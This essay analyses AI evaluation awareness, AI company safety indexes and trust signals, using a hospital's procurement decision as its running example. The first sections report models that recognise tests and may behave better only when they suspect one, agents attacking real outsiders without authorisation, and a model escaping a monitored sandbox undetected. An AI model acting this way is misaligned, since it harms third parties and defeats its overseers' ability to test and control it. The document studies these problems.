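Statistical bounds also assume that evaluation awareness doesn't change a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not one believes one is being tested. A model can have both, just as a nurse can know an inspector is watching and still wash her hands as she always does.

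AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told about a monitor.

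The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicion, or even that it concluded it was in a test. The figure also needs to be compared with how often the model suspects a test during real work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are not. If a model suspected a test equally often on the ward, its suspicions alone would not make its test results a poor guide to its work there.

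Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. According to cheema, the evidence linked awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic's published results give little or no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

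A large test could be almost worthless if the model can tell that it is being tested. In a pessimistic case, a model recognises 96% of trials as tests and never fails those. Only the other 4% provide information about how it behaves when it takes the work to be real, so 3,000 clean trials are equivalent to 120, and the upper bound on its failure rate in such work rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. If the model recognises every trial, adding more doesn't lower the bound.

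A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the open internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. A model has a reason to be careful when it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but it may take risks it would avoid in real use if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

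### Why newer models behaved better

After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI each ran simulations based on the most serious run. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began an attack on outsiders in 83% of Anthropic's simulations, while Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model did so in 0% to 13%. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the lower rates, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

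Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's investigation, write that Opus 5.5's improvement over earlier Anthropic models "may be partially explained" by its greater awareness that it might be in an alignment evaluation. They found that models with this awareness generally did not attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it was too aware of the simulation for them to be confident in the results.

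The two explanations are compatible and may both be partly correct, but each can produce the same test result. The table shows three invented models that all attack in 10% of simulations.

| Why the model does better than Mythos 5 | Simulations in which it suspects a test and holds back | Attack rate in the other simulations | Attack rate over all simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training only | 0% | 10% | 10% |
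| Some of each | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| Recognition of the test only | 88% | 83% | 10% |

If these models met the same situation in real work and didn't suspect a test, they would attack at the rates in the third column. The highest rate is eight times the lowest, but the overall result would not distinguish the models, however many times the researchers repeated the simulation.

A different simulation may not settle the question either. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This result confirms that the newer model does better in simulations and shows how much the rate depends on the simulation, but either explanation could account for the drop.

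Anthropic acknowledges some of this uncertainty. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

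Asking a model about an attack does not reliably show whether it will carry one out. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes from its earlier work, adding evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked under conditions in which they said attacking would harm real people.

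Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, offers a more direct test. Researchers could look for the internal activity that accompanies a model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress that activity, and run the simulation again. Continued good behaviour from a newer model would be evidence that better training explains its conduct, while if it began to attack, that would suggest it had previously behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers would still have to check that they had not disrupted something else. Anthropic's audit shows that detecting such awareness is feasible to some extent, but Cheema complains that the company has not reported the effect of that awareness.

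Reading what a model writes as it reasons is easier but less dependable, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and it substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. If a model still behaves well when it is less suspicious, better training becomes the more likely explanation. GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested in the later experiments shows that tests are not yet realistic enough for every new model. Relying only on a comparison between runs in which a model voices suspicion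 and runs in which it doesn't is also risky, because the runs without suspicion may have given the model less temptation to misbehave.

The hospital can run a realistic test more easily because it can mix old recordings into the normal queue, in the same format as new ones, and keep the resulting drafts away from doctors. A test of whether an agent will attack outsiders has to simulate the outsiders, which gives the model more signs that it is being tested.

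Data from real use removes the need for a convincing simulation, but the largest published search so far mostly covered other material. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew of. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of those four. The larger search is reassuring about what happened in the transcripts it covered, but it is weak evidence of how models behave with customers.

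A search that finds no failures also rules out only the failures it would have caught. If a reviewer spots half of all omissions, 3,000 notes with no reported omission put the rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Agents can be harder to check than notes. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated environment, researchers asked models to try to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

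The hospital can check for omissions by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. This measures the model's real work, so it is informative even if the model behaves differently when tested. But a doctor may have already acted on a note by the time the check finds a missing allergy, and waiting for data from real use is not an acceptable way to test for failures that could kill many people.

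## Scoring AI companies from published evidence

A hospital can check its model's notes against the recordings, but it can't test whether the company behind the model would report a defect or keep the recordings private. Several organisations grade AI companies on such questions. They work mostly from documents the companies have published, so a grade depends on how a company behaves, how much it writes about its behaviour and what the graders decided to count.

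### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. They read the companies' policies, research papers and system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), along with news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. The indicators fall into six domains:

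- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders before release.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks are companies' published plans for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
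- Information sharing covers disclosures, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Reviewers had no fixed weights to apply within a domain, so one could base a governance grade mainly on legal structure and another mainly on whistleblowing. The institute converted the letters to points on the American university scale (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3, and F is 0). It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

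| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
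| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in these scores mean very little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. (The July report's text still lists it as a C+.) Suppose five reviewers grade each domain. If one lowers a grade from B to B-, the domain score falls by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Three such changes among OpenAI's thirty grades would account for its whole decline, and one would erase Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud. Between the two editions, the panel also gained a member and the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how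 far the reviewers disagreed.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a checklist instead of expert grades. A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve as the basis for many products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern what happens once people use it. For example, a company gets one point for disclosing how much computing power the final training run took and another for publishing a whistleblower policy.

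The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic, with the help of an AI agent they had built on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on about eight. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could respond before the scores became final.

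The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data.

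A checklist makes it easy to see why a company lost points, but it gives very different disclosures equal weight. Revealing how much water a training run used earns as many points as revealing who tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but roughly two thirds of that drop came from scoring different companies. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. The researchers also kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Some of the decline did reflect companies disclosing less. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

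### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established principles of risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

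In SaferAI's ratings from mid-2025, no company did better than "weak". Anthropic came first with 35%. Google DeepMind got 20% despite some good safety research, because its policies contained few firm commitments. Its score is fair as a rating of commitments, but would mislead anyone who took it as a rating of safety work.

AI Lab Watch is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman assessed what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the incidents of 2026.

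These projects overlap. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, and it builds on AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. Its own reviewers do the grading, but the projects' ratings are still not fully independent of one another.

### Nobody has checked the companies' claims

The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. A company that lied convincingly about carrying out safety tests would get the same grade as one that had carried them out.

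Outright lies are probably less common than differences between what companies do and what they publish. Suppose three suppliers are bidding for the hospital's contract. The first protects employees who report safety problems and publishes a policy that says so. The second protects them just as well but publishes nothing. The third publishes a similar policy but punishes employees who use it. A score based on documents would rate the first and third the same and the second lowest.

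Reviewers can correct for this only when misconduct becomes public. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down because it was publicly known to have enforced a non-disparagement agreement. They found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted the clean record. The lack of reports could mean that employees had nothing to complain about or that they had no safe way to complain.

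The transparency index is less prone to this problem because it is meant to measure only disclosure. A company that gets no points for energy use has not disclosed how much energy it uses, whether that is a lot or a little. But a company earns the point by disclosing a figure, so a wrong figure could earn it too.

### What happens under different weights

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points in the AI Safety Index. A government that worried only about catastrophic risks might decide to count just two domains, risk assessment and existential safety. Both companies have a C+ in the former and a D+ in the latter, so each would score

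$$\frac{2.3 + 1.3}{2} = 1.8$$

and Google DeepMind would be close behind with 1.65. The tie is partly due to rounding, because the institute reports that OpenAI leads in risk assessment and Anthropic in the other five domains. Still, a clear lead has shrunk to something the published letters can't show.

In the same exercise, Anthropic's first place is fairly secure. Its letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, so OpenAI could overtake it only if nearly all the weight went to risk assessment. The order further down depends more on the weights. If only current harms counted, Meta would fall from fourth to joint sixth, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. If current harms were excluded, xAI would score between 0.64 and 0.78, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would each score between 0.64 and 0.72, so xAI might rise from seventh to fifth.

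None of these weightings suits the hospital, which cares most about its recordings. User privacy is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights throughout, it would make up less than 2% of the overall score.

The transparency index has an indicator on how companies retain and delete data. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI overall, 46 points to 35, but only OpenAI gets the point for this indicator, because Anthropic left it unclear how a request to delete data affects models in training. A hospital could reasonably care more about that one point than about the other 99.

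### Why agreement between the indexes proves little

Eight companies appear in both indexes. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

| Company | Rank in AI Safety Index | Rank in transparency index (score) | *d*² |
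|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 (46) | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 (35) | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 (41) | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 (31) | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 (26) | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 (14) | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 (32) | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 (18) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, which gives a correlation of 0.79. This is high mostly because both indexes put the same three companies at the top. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.2. DeepSeek's rank differs the most between the two indexes. It gets points for transparency because it releases its model's weights and describes how it trained the model, but the safety reviewers gave it an F in four of the six domains.

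The agreement is weak evidence because the indexes reward many of the same disclosures. Both give credit for publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model, for a whistleblower policy, for paying people to report flaws, and for letting outsiders test a model before release. A thorough system card therefore raises a company's score on both indexes, and if the card is wrong, both scores are wrong in the same direction.

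The indexes may also share a bias against Chinese companies, which publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. The institute gave its reviewers notes on Chinese law to help them allow for this. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their indicators may reflect a Western idea of accountability.

One result counts against this sceptical reading. If shared documents were the whole explanation, grades for current harms should agree least with the transparency index, because that domain relies most on tests by outsiders. But the eight companies' letter grades for current harms correlate with their transparency ranks at about 0.91. Companies that are careful about safety may also be careful about disclosure. Or the reviewers, who saw evidence from every domain, may have graded a company higher on current harms because they had a good general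 impression of it. Eight companies and a handful of letter grades are too little data to distinguish these explanations.

### Points for effort

The seven companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored 54 on average, and the six whose reports the researchers prepared scored 25. Wan and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because a company can reveal things in its report that no outsider could have found, and because companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive in general.

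They tried to separate the two with six indicators that depend on something public, such as open weights or a change log, where a company's report should make little difference. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much narrower than the overall gap, so a good part of the overall gap seems to come from the reports. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also account for much of the overall gap. The other four companies that wrote reports averaged 36.5, and Anthropic scored higher than all four without writing one.

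Companies gained further points by responding to their draft scores. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Google and OpenAI finished only six points apart, so the effort a company's policy team puts into responding could affect its score more than a real difference in openness.

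A company that spends weeks writing down what it does becomes more transparent, so a transparency index can reasonably give it a higher score. But the score can mislead people who read it as a measure of trustworthiness, because a small company with two overworked policy staff may be as careful as IBM and still score lower.

The AI Safety Index rewards effort too. Answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. The five companies that responded (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition, and dropped from fourth to seventh. Its grades fell most in information sharing (C to D) and governance (D to F). Governance includes whistleblowing, which many of the survey's questions cover. xAI may also have become worse, and the published grades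 do not show how much of the fall came from its failure to respond.

### Did the grades anticipate the incidents of 2026?

A useful safety grade should help to predict which companies will run into trouble. The best case for the AI Safety Index comes from its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which gave xAI the only F for current harms in December 2025. xAI then faced a scandal over reports that people were using its model Grok to undress people in photographs, including minors. Readers would have had no such warning from the overall grades alone, which placed xAI fourth of eight companies.

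OpenAI's C- for current harms in the same edition was the lowest among the three leading companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. This looks like another success for the grades, but a lawsuit is only an allegation, and some complaints about ChatGPT and self-harm were public before December. With eight companies and six domains, it is also easy to find a low grade that fits a scandal after the event.

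Hashim and Irwin also report that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy. Readers could hardly have anticipated this from the index. The institute does not grade how companies protect their models' weights from theft, because companies seldom disclose it.

The overall grades are a poor match for a simple count of the year's most serious known incidents with AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic got the highest grades, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real targets in a British government test. Mistral got the lowest grade and had no comparable incident that is publicly known.

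Mistral isn't necessarily safer than the leading companies. They have more users and more capable agents, and government institutes test their models more closely, so more can go wrong and someone is more likely to notice. They also publish more about their own failures. Anthropic found some of its incidents by searching its own transcripts.

Suppose one company's agents carry out a billion tasks a year and cause a serious incident once in every 100 million tasks. Another company's agents carry out 50 million tasks a year and cause a serious incident once in every 5 million. Each company has ten incidents a year. The first looks for them carefully and publishes nine, while the second publishes one. The second company's agents are 20 times as dangerous per task, but someone who read only about the published incidents would conclude that the first company was nine times as bad.

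To test properly whether the grades predict incidents, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as an incident, estimate how much work each company's models do, and use evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty, such as reports from victims. They could test the July grades only against incidents after 3 June, because earlier incidents helped determine those grades. Nobody has published such a test, so it is unknown whether the grades predict incidents. The Grok case suggests that grades for particular domains are more likely to do so than the overall score.

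### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less informative once people treat it as a target. Suppose four of ten AI companies protect whistleblowers. Those four and one other have published a whistleblowing policy, so a reader who sees a policy can be 80% confident that the company protects whistleblowers. Then an index starts awarding points for a policy, and the other five companies have their lawyers write one. The average score rises, although no company treats whistleblowers any differently. A reader who sees a policy can now be only 40% confident, the same as without seeing one.

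Published indexes can encourage companies to focus on raising their scores. The Future of Life Institute lists ways each company can improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". For several companies, these include publishing a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Companies should do both, but a company can publish a framework and later weaken it, as several did with their pledges to pause development. In July, companies without any framework still got some credit for signing safety commitments that one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

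Early editions of the transparency index gave points for nearly uninformative statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". In the 2025 edition, developers are instead asked which capabilities they specifically optimised for. That edition was also the first to provide sample answers, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow their format, which shows how closely a company will follow a scoring scheme when it wants a high score. This doesn't by itself show that IBM was gaming the index. Its answers contain real information, including an estimate that its model cost $10 million to build.

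Other companies seem to aim only for a respectable result. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

Index makers can replace indicators that have become too easy, but then they can't compare scores from one year to the next. They can also choose indicators that are hard to satisfy without doing what those indicators are meant to measure. The transparency index now counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company releases the code and prompts. Anyone can then rerun the evaluation, so a company that exaggerated its results risks being caught. Only IBM released the code and prompts for its risk evaluations.

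### The case for publishing indexes anyway

Defenders of indexes reply that indexes are meant to make companies react. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) for the first time asked companies to report on themselves. Fourteen did, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. For some, this included how much computing power they had used for training. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in about six months. Much of the rise was due to the new way of collecting information, but that information had not been public before.

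Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence from other fields. In 2017, researchers showed that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A later audit found that these three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, but that Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, had gaps as large as the original ones. The comparison makes it more likely that publicity caused the improvement, since all five companies had access to similar technology. A separate study, based on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, concluded that an index ranking technology companies on privacy and free expression had clearly influenced the companies.

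The Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument for its survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time and given the public critical new information. As of July, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblower policies, but reviewers could learn something about them from survey answers and related documents.

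This argument is a good defence of publishing indexes, but a weaker defence of believing the scores. Wan and colleagues describe their index as a way both to measure companies and to shape them. These aims conflict, because an index changes companies' behaviour by giving them a score to aim for. If a company publishes its first whistleblower policy to gain a point, its employees can hold it to that policy, but the point is weaker evidence than it used to be of how the company treats them.

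Influence of this kind also depends on companies caring about the result. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

The disclosures are useful even without the ranking. The researchers publish each company's full report, so the hospital can read what a supplier has said about deleting data and ask for the same wording in its contract.

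## Judging promises, disclosures and other trust signals

A hospital that reads an AI company's pledges, certificates and incident reports wants to know how the company will behave when nobody is watching. These signals help only if trustworthy companies are more likely to send them than untrustworthy companies are. That depends largely on what each kind of company has to spend or give up to send them.

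### When a signal is informative

The economist Michael Spence analysed the problem in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is. But if less able people find a degree harder to earn, having one can be evidence of ability even when the applicant learned nothing useful from it.

Suppose that a company gains business worth 10 by agreeing to surprise inspections. They cost a trustworthy company 4, because it has little to fix, and an untrustworthy one 15. The trustworthy company comes out 6 ahead and the untrustworthy one would lose 5, so only the trustworthy one agrees. In general, a signal separates the two when

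$$c_T < B < c_U$$

where *B* is the benefit and *c* is the cost to a trustworthy (*T*) or untrustworthy (*U*) company. If the signal is instead a web page about the company's commitment to safety, which costs either company 1, both gain 9 by publishing it. The page then gives outsiders no information. A high price doesn't help if everyone pays it, because both companies would still send a signal that cost each of them 8.

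Few real signals separate companies perfectly. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an imperfect one:

$$\frac{P(T \mid s)}{P(U \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid T)}{P(s \mid U)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(U)}$$

If 80% of trustworthy companies and 40% of untrustworthy ones send a signal, seeing it doubles the odds that a company is trustworthy. If untrustworthy companies send it more often than trustworthy ones do, seeing it lowers those odds.

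### A seal that pointed the wrong way

That last possibility has happened. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors about privacy. He checked which of about half a million of the most popular sites had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, or from its stricter competitor, BBBOnLine. To see how the sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

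| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

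Spence's condition may explain this. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one. BBBOnLine required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, which is harder for a bad site to produce. But BBBOnLine's better result is based on only three untrustworthy sites and is not statistically significant.

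The TRUSTe seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less reputable sites could then exploit until users noticed.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of Edelman's study that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Neither figure shows that TRUSTe rejected the right applicants, and a site can change its privacy policy without treating anyone better. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a sign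 of good conduct in general. His study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what users cared about, not that sites broke TRUSTe's rules. A hospital that sees a "responsible AI" seal should find out what the certifier tests and how often it refuses or revokes certification.

### Pledges to pause

Anthropic made a well-known safety pledge in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under this pledge, the company would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

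Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, according to the Future of Life Institute, it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic's main argument is that the level of risk depends on every leading developer, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Anthropic (2026) also promised new measures to make its decisions more transparent when it announced the change.

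The institute's reviewers found similar retreats at three other companies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. The reviewers see all the developers' frameworks as sharing the reasoning that a company need not apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

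Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to discount phrases like "moving goalpost", but not the finding itself, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

An honest company expects to lose more by making a pledge that nobody can enforce than a dishonest company does, whereas a good signal needs the reverse. Suppose a pledge earns a company goodwill worth 10 and has a 20% chance of requiring a pause, which would mean a loss of 30. A company that intends to keep its word expects to lose 6, while one that intends to break it would face only criticism, a loss of perhaps 5, and so expects to lose just 1. Both expected losses are smaller than the goodwill, so both companies will make the pledge. If the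 goodwill were worth 5 instead, only the dishonest company would make it.

A large enough penalty can make even a dishonest company keep its pledge. If breaking the pledge cost 40, the dishonest company would rather pause, since pausing costs 30. The pledge still wouldn't show which company was honest, but outsiders would no longer need to know. The four companies' pledges were voluntary, so the main penalty for dropping them was criticism.

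Anthropic may well be right that if the most careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and could have foreseen that they might not pause. Its argument is a reason to think the original pledge was unwise, but it doesn't make the pledge any more reliable.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it made the change openly and explained it. This was better than keeping the old wording and ignoring it, and is evidence of the company's candour. Even so, the hospital has less reason to rely on Anthropic's other promises if they would be expensive to keep and the company can rewrite them on its own.

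### A six-week delay

Actions can be better evidence than pledges because the company has already given something up to take them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic ordered the delay to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, that no incident had prompted it, and that the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to working on safety.

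Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, which helps explain why the estimate is so much shorter than six weeks.

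The group expects more from another step Amodei announced, a trial of a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If the wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These estimates concern the delay's effect on the world, whereas its value as a signal depends on what it cost Anthropic. A delay that did almost nothing for safety could still be good evidence of the company's priorities if a less scrupulous company would not have accepted the cost. That cost is unclear. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. The delay could still be a useful signal, since in Spence's model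 the trustworthy company profits from sending its signal. But the rise in share price doesn't support the idea that the delay was a sacrifice, and one morning's share price reflects many other things.

Outsiders also can't see what Anthropic would have done without the pause. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, it would have given up nothing by pausing. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

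Internal records could settle the matter, particularly a training schedule from before the decision and logs of how the company used its chips in November and December. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that outside evaluators have begun work under Anthropic's promise to give them roughly the same access as employees, and they would be well placed to examine these records. The transfer of more than 100 staff is harder to explain as routine, although the company could later move them back without telling anyone.

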